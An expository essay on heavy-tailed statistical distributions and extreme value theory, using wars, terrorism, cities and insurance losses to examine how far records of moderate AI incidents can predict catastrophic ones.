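# Heavy-tailed harm and the limits of predicting catastrophe from incident records

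## What heavy-tailed harm is

A type of harm is heavy-tailed when most of its events are small and a few are so large that they account for much of the total damage. War is a standard example. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Three-quarters of them killed fewer than about 27,000 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Studying only the ordinary wars would teach someone a good deal about how often wars break out but very little about how bad one can get.

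Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem. AI systems have caused mostly moderate harm for several years and, so far, no catastrophe. What that record implies about the chance of a catastrophe depends on the kind of tail AI harm has. The terms for discussing this question come mostly from insurance and statistics.

### Frequency, severity and the tail

Insurers distinguish frequency, which is how often harmful events occur, from severity, which is the size of the harm from one event in money, deaths or another stated unit. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, illustrates both with a fund that insures local government property in Wisconsin. In 2010 the fund's 1,110 policyholders filed 1,377 claims. Almost two-thirds of them filed none, and one filed 239. These counts measure only frequency, because they would be the same whether each claim was for a broken window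 or a burnt-out school.

The body of a severity distribution is the range where most events fall, and the tail is the range of the few largest. No natural line divides them, so analysts modeling the tail pick a threshold, a size above which their model is meant to hold. They then use the exceedance probability, the chance that an event is at least a given size. If 3 claims in 100 come to $1 million or more, the exceedance probability at $1 million is 3%. Tails differ in how fast this probability falls as size increases.

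### Thin tails, lognormals and power laws

Human height has a thin tail. Most adult men are about 180 cm tall, and the tallest and shortest on record measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Heights roughly follow a bell curve, in which values quickly become rarer the further they are above the average. About 1 in 740 values on a bell curve lie more than three standard deviations above the average, and about 1 in a billion lie more than six.

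A distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. On an exponential curve, every added unit of size cuts the exceedance probability by the same factor. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook, defines this formally using the average of exp(tX), where X is the size of an event and t is a positive number. The tail is light if this average is finite for some t, and heavy if it is infinite for every t because large events do not become rare fast enough to offset the exponential weight on them.

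Some statisticians use the term more narrowly, for distributions with an infinite variance or some other infinite moment. That would exclude the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Newman gives the example of North American birds, whose counts for 591 species span more than five orders of magnitude and are probably lognormal. *Powerlaw* (2013), the paper behind a widely used software package, explains that lognormals tend to appear when several positive random quantities are multiplied together. For example, the cost of a data breach might be the number of records stolen, times the share that criminals exploit, times the loss on each exploited record.

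Power laws have even heavier tails. Above some threshold, the probability of exceeding a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −α, where α is a constant called the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. City populations are a familiar example. New York had 8 million people in the 2000 census, while the smallest town in the United States, by one reckoning, had 52. For cities above 40,000 people, Newman's estimates imply a tail index of 1.3, so raising the population cutoff tenfold leaves about a twentieth as many cities, whether the cutoff starts at 100,000 or 500,000. Only power laws look the same at every scale in this way.

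Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails with height and wealth. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. A thin-tailed total builds up from many moderate contributions, while a heavy-tailed total comes mostly from one. Taleb also notes that as the tails of a bell-shaped distribution get fatter, a larger share of observations falls close to the average, so a heavy-tailed process can look calmer than a thin-tailed one most of the time. On the bell curve, 68% of observations lie within one standard deviation, compared with between 75% and 95% in fat-tailed data such as financial returns.

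### Two curves that agree on ordinary events

For a power law that starts at size 1 with a tail index of 1.5, the probability that an event exceeds size x is x^(−1.5). Setting this to one half gives a median of 1.59, and setting it to one tenth gives a 90th percentile of 4.64.

A lognormal can also be fitted to the same two points, the median and the 90th percentile. The logarithm then follows a bell curve centred at the logarithm of the median, ln 1.59, or 0.462. The 90th percentile of any bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre. Here its logarithm is 1.535, so the standard deviation is (1.535 − 0.462) / 1.2816 = 0.837. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, which is 4.95 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of exceeding 100 is about 3.7 in 10 million.

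| Size of event | Power law, chance of at least this size | Lognormal, chance of at least this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 4.64 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 72 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 150 trillion |

The two curves agree exactly at the median and the 90th percentile. The power law makes events of size 10 or more a little over twice as likely as the lognormal does, and events of size 100 or more about 2,700 times as likely. Even so, about nine in ten samples of 100 events from the power law would contain no event of size 100 or more. Under the power law, events that large account for a tenth of all harm over the long run, although they are only one event in a thousand. Under the lognormal, they account for about one part in 50,000.

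Real data can also fail to distinguish a lognormal from a power law. *Powerlaw* reports that the two fit the frequencies of words in a text equally well. A lognormal can even produce extreme values more often than a power law. If the median stays at 1.59 but the standard deviation of the logarithm rises to 2, the lognormal exceeds 100 about once in 52 events, far more often than the power law above. Its 90th percentile would then be about 21, so the body of the distribution would look different as well. The frequency of these extreme values is a good reason to prefer the wider definition of heavy-tailed for harm.

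### What the tail index does to averages

The average event under that same power law has size 3. Events between 1 and 10 contribute 2.05 of that average, events between 10 and 100 contribute 0.65, and events between 100 and 1,000 contribute 0.21. Events in each band are ten times larger but about 32 times rarer than those in the band below, so each band adds roughly a third as much and the total converges to 3.

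The variance depends on the squares of the sizes. With each tenfold step up in size, the squares grow a hundredfold while the events become only 32 times rarer. Each band therefore adds about three times as much as the one below, and the sum grows without limit. For this reason, any power law with a tail index of 2 or less has infinite variance. If the index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, because events ten times larger are at most ten times rarer and every band adds at least as much as the last.

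Any actual set of measurements has a finite average. Newman explains that this average varies widely from one sample to the next, because a sample occasionally contains a value so large that it outweighs the rest. The average never settles as data accumulate. For harm, the true average cannot be infinite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. But if that limit is far above anything yet observed, the true average depends mostly on where the limit is, and past events give little help in estimating it.

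Clauset illustrates heavy tails by supposing that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. An observer meeting these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones, then someone tall enough to change the estimated average abruptly. Clauset argues that wars follow the same pattern.

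Papers on power laws quote two different exponents. The tail index is the exponent of the exceedance probability. Many papers instead quote the exponent of the density, which describes how the probability of an event of almost exactly size x falls as x grows. The density exponent is always one higher than the tail index, because adding up the density over all sizes from x upwards changes the power by one. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard guide to fitting power laws, uses alpha for the density exponent, as does Newman, whereas Taleb uses alpha for the tail index. Subtracting one from a density exponent makes it comparable with a tail index.

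| Quantity | Source | Density exponent | Tail index | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of US bestselling books | Newman | 3.51 | 2.51 | finite | finite |
| Populations of US cities | Newman | 2.30 | 1.30 | finite | infinite |
| Battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries | Newman | 1.80 | 0.80 | infinite | infinite |
| Battle deaths per war | Clauset | 1.53 | 0.53 | infinite | infinite |

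The 1.80 is a density exponent. It converts to a tail index of 0.80, which implies that wars have no well-defined average severity. Mistaking 1.80 for the tail index would lead to the opposite conclusion. These estimates apply only above a threshold (7,061 battle deaths, in Clauset's case), and Newman regards some of his power-law identifications as unconfirmed. Clauset and colleagues put the typical density exponent between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2, where the mean exists but the variance does not.

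### The question about AI

If AI has caused years of moderate harm and no catastrophe, what follows about the chance of one?

The most widely quoted figures concern frequency. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI. Evidence on severity is patchier. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) graded incidents involving autonomous vehicles and placed 96% of them in the two lowest categories, negligible and minor, and only three incidents in "substantial". Outside autonomous vehicles, the worst cases may be getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, contrasts the refund policies that AI systems invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits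 of 2025.

All of this falls far short of what risk analysts usually mean by catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defined catastrophic harm as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, with equivalents for less tangible harms.

One extreme answer is that the record implies nothing. Taleb holds that for very fat-tailed phenomena there is no evidence in the body of the distribution. That seems stronger than the worked example supports. The two curves already differ at size 10, so a large enough collection of moderate events would help to tell them apart, provided that each curve kept its shape further out. How far such inference can go is a question about estimation error and extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The opposite answer is that years without a catastrophe show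 one to be unlikely. This needs an argument that the tail is thin, which a count of incidents cannot supply. Years without a catastrophe do not show that the tail is heavy, either.

Estimating a tail index requires severity in units that can be multiplied and divided, which are usually easier to find for cities and wars than for AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes about 1,500 incidents rated this way, on a scale where a 4 does not mean twice the harm of a 2.

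It can also be unclear what counts as one event. Users of the Grok chatbot produced sexualised deepfakes at a peak of some 6,700 images an hour. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) scores the whole episode 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, though each image alone might have scored 2 or 3. Harm to many victims at once from a single cause, which insurers call correlated loss, is a particular worry because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to a figure cited by Trout and colleagues.

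Predicting catastrophe from incident records also assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing events does not change over time. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so most of the incident record comes from systems much weaker than those now in use.

Governments must decide whether to act on this record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A government that plans to regulate once incidents become bad enough is relying on severity to rise gradually enough to give warning before a disaster. In the example, this is much riskier under the power law than under the lognormal. When an event reaches size 100 for the first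 time, the chance that its size is at least 200 is about 1% under the lognormal and 35% under the power law. Under the power law, the chance that its size is at least 1,000 is about 3%.

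## What theory says moderate events reveal about extreme ones

A real record does not show which probability distribution produced it, and it has no data beyond its largest event. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of engineers who treat any flood above the worst on record as impossible, even though that flood itself exceeded every earlier one. To estimate the probability of a flood or loss larger than any on record, an analyst needs a rule for extending the distribution past the data, and extreme value theory supplies one.

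### The generalized Pareto distribution

The rule rests on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the mid-1970s. The theorem describes excesses, the amounts by which events exceed a threshold. Under mild conditions, the distribution of these excesses approaches the generalized Pareto family as the threshold rises, almost regardless of the shape of the original distribution's body.

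In this family the chance that an excess is larger than x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ is in the same units as the events, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A negative shape means sizes have an upper limit, and a shape of zero gives the exponential distribution. A positive shape gives a power law far out in the tail, with a tail index of 1/ξ.

| Shape ξ | Tail index | Chance that the excess is over 10 times the scale | Chance that it is over 100 times the scale |
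|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none (upper limit at 5 times the scale) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | none (exponential) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10^43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 28 |

Raising the threshold changes the scale but not the shape. This property, called threshold stability, makes extrapolation possible, because a shape measured on losses of a few million dollars should still hold for losses of a few billion. It also means that a power law has no typical large event. With a tail index of 1.5, losses above $10 million average $30 million, and losses above $1 billion average $3 billion. On a bell curve, the average value beyond four standard deviations is only about 4.2 standard deviations.

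The theorem, however, describes a limit that real thresholds don't reach. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that excesses from a normal distribution approach the exponential so slowly that in practice the fitted shape is negative. With a lognormal distribution, the fitted shape can instead be too high. For example, if the median is 1.59 and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the best-matching shape just above the 90th percentile is about 0.87, which looks like a power law with a tail index of 1.15. The true shape gradually falls towards zero at higher thresholds. An analyst who kept it at 0.87 would estimate a chance of about 1 in 21,000 for an event whose real chance is 1 in a million.

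### What 100 losses reveal about a $10 billion loss

The best-known way to measure a power-law tail is the Hill estimator, published in 1975. The analyst divides the size of each event above the threshold by the threshold, then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The average estimates the shape, and its reciprocal estimates the tail index. The method works because, when the tail follows a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution whose mean is one over the index.

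Suppose a record holds 100 losses above a threshold of $1 million, and the natural logarithms of the ratios of loss to threshold average 0.667. The estimated tail index is 1/0.667, or 1.5. Its standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses, or 1.5/√100 = 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8. A loss of $10 billion is 10,000 times the threshold. If the index is 1.2, the chance that a given loss above the threshold reaches $10 billion is 10,000^(−1.2), about 1.6 in 100,000. If the index is 1.8, the chance is about 6 in 100 million, or about 250 times smaller.

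| Size of loss | Index 1.8 | Index 1.5 | Index 1.2 | Highest chance over lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 63 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| $100 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 16 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 63 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 63,000 | 250 |

Every tenfold step away from the threshold multiplies the uncertainty by about four. Moderate losses therefore provide a fair amount of information about losses ten times larger but very little about losses ten thousand times larger. Narrowing the range at $10 billion to a factor of two would take about 6,100 losses above $1 million.

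Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because Hill's formula assumes a power law and gives a positive shape whatever the data. An analyst can instead fit the generalized Pareto family by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the data most probable. This allows for thin tails, but the standard error of the shape rises from ξ/√n to (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With the same 100 losses, the interval for the tail index widens to between 1.0 and 2.9. The variance may therefore be finite or infinite, and the lower end of the interval is about where the mean becomes infinite.

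The intervals can also be wrong. Cui, Rohe and Zhang's (2013) *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* tested the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting a model to many resampled copies of the data. They simulated records of 1,000 events from three known distributions and estimated the chance of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true chance 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In the 71% case, the fitting procedure set the threshold itself, and it tended to set it too low and make the tail too heavy.

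### Choosing a threshold

*Extremes and regular variation* (2020) describes "two conflicting dangers" in choosing how much data to use. A high threshold leaves few events and a large random error. A low one includes ordinary events, which distort the estimate because they carry information about the body of the distribution instead of the tail. According to *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011), there is almost never a threshold above which the generalized Pareto distribution fits exactly, and the best compromise depends on the purpose. A bias that would be unacceptable in an insurance premium may be acceptable elsewhere if it makes the estimate more stable.

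Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. The record contains 3,311 days with more than 2 mm of rain. They estimated the 100-year level, the daily rainfall that a summer's wettest day has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding. The 14 methods that fitted the full generalized Pareto gave estimates between 108 and 125 mm. The 21 based on Hill's estimator or its relatives gave estimates between 48 and 348 mm.

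The lowest estimate, 48 mm, is plainly wrong, since 45 days in the record had more rain than that. Three methods that kept over 500 days gave the most extreme estimates (48, 70 and 348 mm), because ordinary rainy days distorted the tail estimate in both directions. The other 18 methods gave between 107 and 180 mm.

Belzile and Davison conclude that no approach to choosing a threshold is entirely satisfactory, partly because the body of a distribution usually changes into the tail gradually, so no correct threshold exists. In their simulations, maximum likelihood also performed worse once the shape parameter reached 0.5, which corresponds to a tail index of 2 or lower. The estimates for city populations and war deaths fall well inside this range, although Belzile and Davison say such tails are rare in applications, which may be true of rainfall.

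### Why the sample average is usually too low

Under heavy tails, the average of the recorded losses usually falls below the true mean, so even estimating the average loss may require extrapolation. In a power law with a tail index of 1.5, about 81% of events are smaller than the mean. For the "80/20" distribution, where a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the figure at 92%. Most samples miss the rare events that raise the mean, and the few that include one overestimate it by a wide margin. For a power law with an index α between 1 and 2, the share of samples whose average is too low approaches 1/α as the samples grow, which is two in three at an index of 1.5 and 88% at 1.14.

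More data helps, but slowly. Taleb's book gives the number of observations a heavy-tailed distribution needs for its average to be as accurate as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. In the family of stable distributions, those with a single heavy tail need 737 at an index of 1.5, about 1.9 million at 1.25 and 186 trillion at 1.125. Plain power laws can also need many observations, even when their variance is finite. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) finds that a Pareto distribution with an index of 3 needs 543.

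Taleb recommends estimating the tail index first and calculating the mean from it. For a power law that starts at the threshold, the mean is the threshold times α/(α − 1). For the 100 losses above, this gives an estimated mean of $3 million, and the interval for the index gives a range of $2.25 million to $6 million. This method makes better use of the data because the index accounts for large losses that have not yet happened.

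The formula becomes unstable near an index of 1, though. An index of 1.05 implies a mean of $21 million, and an index of 1 or less implies no finite mean at all. One version in the book discards estimates of 1 or below, which assumes that the mean is finite, but insurers often need to find out whether it is. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, call a finite expected loss a necessary condition for insurability.

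A single very large event can be far more informative than many moderate ones. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners described the cause as a "10 sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations. Such a move has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 on a bell curve, but 1 in 203 on a comparable curve with a tail index of 2. Taleb calculates that someone who had been 99.9% sure of the bell curve should lower that probability to about 2 in 10^18 after such a move. Quiet days cannot provide evidence this strong for thin tails, because heavy-tailed processes also have many quiet days.

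### Bounded harm and the shadow mean

Harm always has a limit, so its true mean must be finite, and an infinite mean describes only a formula. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, agree that a bounded quantity cannot strictly follow a power law. But they argue that when the limit lies far beyond anything observed, the data look the same with or without it, so the sample average is as unreliable as it would be under a real power law.

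They propose calculating a "shadow mean", the average that the bounded process would have over the long run, including events it has not yet produced. The analyst first stretches the data so that the upper limit moves to infinity. With a limit of 7.2 billion deaths, a war that killed 73 million people becomes one that killed 73.4 million, so the observed wars hardly change. A war that killed half of humanity would become one of 5 billion deaths, and one that killed 99% would become one of 33 billion. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched data, converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculates its mean up to the limit.

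Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied this method to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. They rescaled the casualties to the 2015 world population. Above a threshold of 145,000 casualties, the shape parameter was 1.59, equivalent to a tail index of 0.63, which would imply an infinite mean if casualties had no upper limit. The shadow mean was 36.9 million casualties per conflict, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. At other thresholds, it was 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample average. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics.

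The shadow mean does not depend much on the exact limit. Raising the limit from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the mean only to 40.4 million. At this tail index the mean grows roughly as the limit to the power 0.37, so a limit ten times higher would make it about 2.3 times larger. This sensitivity hardly matters for deaths, because the size of the world population is well known, but it matters more for financial harm, where the limit is harder to set. Taleb and Cirillo note that a company cannot lose more than its capitalisation but can do more harm than that to others. Each contract a reinsurer sells usually has a cap too, but many contracts can cover the same source of risk.

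The method also assumes that the curve bends in a particular way as it nears the limit. Cutting the power law off abruptly would give a higher mean, especially when the index is below 1. The historical data cannot be used to tell which assumption is right, because no conflict in them killed more than 19% of the world's population.

A finite mean can still be very hard to estimate from observation. Cirillo and Taleb put the shadow standard deviation at 308 million, more than eight times the mean. Reducing the standard error of a simple average to 10% of the mean would take about 7,000 conflicts above the threshold, far more than are recorded in two thousand years of history.

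### Where heavy tails come from

Exponential growth that stops at a random time produces a power law. If an outbreak doubles every week and has a 50% chance of stopping before each doubling, its chance of reaching at least 1,024 times its starting size, which takes ten doublings, is 1 in 1,024, and the tail index is 1. The index rises to about 1.5 if the chance of stopping is 65% and falls to about 0.5 if it is 30%. At a given growth rate, a faster response therefore makes the tail lighter.

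*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the general result that if the total growth rate is exponentially distributed, the final size follows a power law. Small errors in forecasting the growth rate can therefore become enormous errors in the predicted death toll. When growth instead runs for a fixed number of random steps, the final size tends towards a lognormal distribution.

Cascades can also produce heavy tails, and two systems with almost the same record of small failures can have very different worst cases. In the simplest model, a branching process, each failure triggers a random number of further failures, with an average of m. If m is below 1, every cascade dies out, and the average size is 1/(1 − m). Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 increases that average from 10 failures to 100. If the number of failures each one triggers has a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts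 of independent events, the share of cascades that stop at the first failure falls only from 41% to 37%. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law with a tail index of one half up to an exponential cut-off at a scale of about 190 failures when m is 0.9 and 20,000 when it is 0.99.

A shared cause can turn many small risks into one large one. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies fail each year, and the chance that 50 or more do is below one in a billion billion. If instead half of each company's risk comes from a supplier they all share, an ordinary year has about 5 failures, but one year in 200 all 1,000 companies fail. Each company's risk is still about 1%, and 95% of decades pass without a mass failure.

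### When extrapolation is sound

Extrapolating from moderate events to extreme ones requires that the same process produce both. Outbreaks and cascades can meet this condition, because small and large ones spread in the same way and the small ones stop sooner. The shared supplier does not meet it, because independent failures come from separate causes, and no number of them would show how often the supplier fails. Even when a curve fits the moderate events smoothly, a second process of this kind could produce events larger than any on record.

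The process must also be stationary. Suppose that 90 of the 100 losses above $1 million occurred when the tail index was 1.8, and 10 occurred after it fell to 1.2. Hill's formula applied to all of them would give about 1.7, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.1 that excludes the current value. The estimated chance of a $10 billion loss would be less than a hundredth of the current chance. Analysts can study separate periods or let the threshold change with time, but Belzile and Davison warn that models with changing thresholds need a lot of data.

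The formula for the standard error also assumes independent events. If the 100 losses came in 20 groups of five near-identical losses, say from 20 attacks that each hit five companies, the record would contain only about 20 independent observations. The interval for the tail index would then run from 0.8 to 2.2, which includes values with an infinite mean. A common remedy is to keep only the largest event in each group. Cui and colleagues note that the terrorism estimates similarly assume each death toll is an independent draw from a distribution fixed in space and time, and they were wary of the conclusions for that reason.

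Finally, the tail must contain enough events. Belzile and Davison suggest at least about 20 above the threshold, which is enough to fit a curve but leaves a wide margin of error. This requirement conflicts with the need for the events to come from a single process, because the safest way to exclude ordinary events is to raise the threshold, which leaves fewer events to fit. With a tail index of 1.5, raising it from $1 million to $10 million would leave about 3 of the 100 losses.

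## Statistical tests of power-law claims in small samples

A tail is much easier to extrapolate if it follows a power law, so researchers often check whether their data follow one. For over a century, they usually did so with a graph. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so they plotted the frequency of events against their size on such axes and looked for a line, whose slope gives the exponent. Vilfredo Pareto studied wealth this way at the end of the nineteenth century.

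### Why a straight line proves little

Other distributions also look fairly straight on such a graph, especially in small samples. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values, all at least 15, from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight, although the exponential is not heavy-tailed. r², the standard measure of how well a line fits, does not help much. A low r² would count against a power law, but a lognormal can also produce a high r² because it can follow a power law closely over several orders of magnitude.

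The slope can also be badly wrong. In another test, the same researchers generated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted straight lines to histograms of them. Equal-width bins gave a tail index of 0.39, and bins that widened in proportion to size gave 0.19. Both estimates imply an infinite mean, although the distribution's true mean is finite. The standard errors, 0.05 and 0.02, were too small to reveal the mistake. Plotting the exceedance probability instead gave indices close to 1.5. However, each point on that plot counts every event beyond it, so neighbouring points are correlated and the usual formula greatly understates the standard error.

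### The procedure

Clauset and colleagues replaced the graph with a procedure that first estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood. For continuous data, this is the Hill estimator, which gave 1.50 on the data for which the histograms had given misleading estimates. Whole numbers, such as death counts, need a different formula. When they applied the continuous formula to whole numbers starting at 1, they got a tail index of 3.46 instead of the true 1.5, which would make a dangerous tail look fairly mild. They treat estimates from fewer than about 50 events with caution.

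The exponent depends on the threshold, so the analyst has to choose one. For each possible threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the values above it and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed exceedance curves, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The threshold with the smallest gap is chosen. The gap tends to widen if the threshold is too low, because ordinary events are included, or too high, because the few remaining values have more random scatter. In simulations, this method worked well when about 1,000 or more values lay above the true threshold, which is more than most disaster records contain.

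Anyone can fit a power law to any data, so the third step tests whether the fit is plausible. The analyst generates about 2,500 artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it, then fits a new power law to each and measures the gap again. Without the refitting, the artificial gaps would be too large, because only the real data would have a curve chosen to match them. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues rule out the power law if this share is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the data do not rule out the power law.

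The last step compares the power law with rivals such as the lognormal, the exponential, the stretched exponential and the power law with an exponential cut-off. The stretched exponential's exceedance probability falls exponentially with a power of the size, while the power law with a cut-off behaves like a power law up to some scale and then falls much faster. For each pair, the analyst calculates how probable the data are under each distribution and takes the logarithm of the ratio, whose sign indicates which distribution fits better. The analyst then uses a second p-value to judge whether chance alone could have produced that sign, and if it could, the result is undecided. In simulations with power-law and lognormal data, choosing by the sign alone often picked the wrong distribution at moderate sample sizes. Allowing an undecided result cut the errors to a few per thousand.

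Neither test can make up for a lack of data. With samples of up to about 100 values, the average p-value for the power law stayed above 0.1 even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

### What happened to 24 supposed power laws

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. The goodness-of-fit test ruled out the plain power law for seven of them. Comparisons with rival distributions weakened the case for most of the others.

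| Support for a power law | Number | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Good: no rival is plausible | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: rivals are plausible too | 10 | Wars, terrorist attacks, blackouts, cities, religions, bird sightings, book sales, citations, papers per mathematician, protein interactions |
| Only with an exponential cut-off | 10 | Earthquakes, forest fires, solar flares, surnames, telephone calls, email address books, species per genus, Internet connections, web hits, web links |
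| None | 3 | Sizes of web files, wealth of the richest Americans, a bacterium's metabolic network |

The tests ruled out the lognormal only for the data set on web files. Clauset and colleagues conclude that no test is likely to distinguish a lognormal from a power law without an extremely large data set. They suggest looking instead for a mechanism that would favour one or the other.

In *Science* in 2012, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter used these results to criticise loose claims about power laws. They argued that the data are typically insufficient, that explanations of the mechanism are almost always too limited, and that most reported power laws had failed statistical testing, "sometimes rather epically". They also pointed out that adding up many heavy-tailed quantities can produce a power law, which makes finding one less remarkable. This happens when the quantities have infinite variance.

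The economist Robin Hanson drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. In *Rah Power Laws*, published on Overcoming Bias, he noted that only three data sets had less than moderate support, and that no specific rival clearly beat the power law in any of them. His count treats the ten data sets that need a cut-off as successes. Only one of the 24 passed every step as a plain power law, so Stumpf and Porter's reading is better if the question is whether anyone has identified a power law.

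The cut-off matters more for catastrophe than either count. Hanson later added a comment by Cosma Shalizi, one of the procedure's inventors, that a cut-off suppresses the gigantic events that make power laws alarming, and Hanson agreed that this reduces worst-case fears. This is less reassuring for harm caused by people. The records of wars and blackouts showed no clear sign of a cut-off, but with only 70 and 59 events above their thresholds, compared with 11,697 for earthquakes, they may be too small to reveal one.

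### How unlikely was 11 September 2001?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York was an outlier, given the history of terrorism. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. It recorded 2,749 deaths in the New York attack, more than five times as many as in the next deadliest, an August 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack before fitting any model so that it would not influence the estimate of its own probability.

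Attacks with at least 10 deaths fit a power law with a density exponent of 2.4, or a tail index of 1.4. The goodness-of-fit p-value was 0.40, so the data did not rule out a power law. Under this fit, the chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths kills at least 2,749 people is roughly (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The record contains 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the expected number that kill at least 2,749 people is about 0.38, and the chance of at least one is about 32%.

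Lowering the threshold for the same power law from 10 deaths to one reduces this result to 18%. That curve predicts that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill 10 or more people, when the true figure is 7.5%, so its extrapolation to larger attacks starts from too low a share.

The full study allowed for more uncertainty by refitting each model to 10,000 resampled copies of the data. For each copy, Clauset and Woodard calculated the chance of at least one attack of this size, then averaged the results.

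| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, threshold 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, threshold 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh in each copy | 35% | 18–67% |

Likelihood-ratio tests did not distinguish the power law from the lognormal (p = 0.78) or the stretched exponential (p = 0.44), as both p-values were far above the 0.1 threshold. The sample has too few very large attacks to separate the models. For the 994 attacks, the power law predicts 1.6 with 1,000 or more deaths. A lognormal that predicts the same number of attacks with at least 100 deaths, and matches Clauset and Woodard's lognormal estimate at 2,749 deaths, predicts 0.8. The one such attack in the record is consistent with either prediction.

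Clauset and Woodard had decided to call the attack statistically unlikely if its probability was below 1%. Every model in the table gave a much higher probability, so they concluded that the attack was not an outlier. They did not average the models' estimates because averaging can hide uncertainty about the shape of the tail. Their conclusion is fairly secure because it depends only on the tail being heavy, which is true in all three models.

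### The published discussion

The journal published Clauset and Woodard's paper with six discussions. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), the discussants questioned how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Clauset and Woodard had treated a good fit to the power law as justification for assuming independence. A good fit does not justify that assumption, because the overall distribution of sizes looks the same whether the attacks occurred independently or in clusters.

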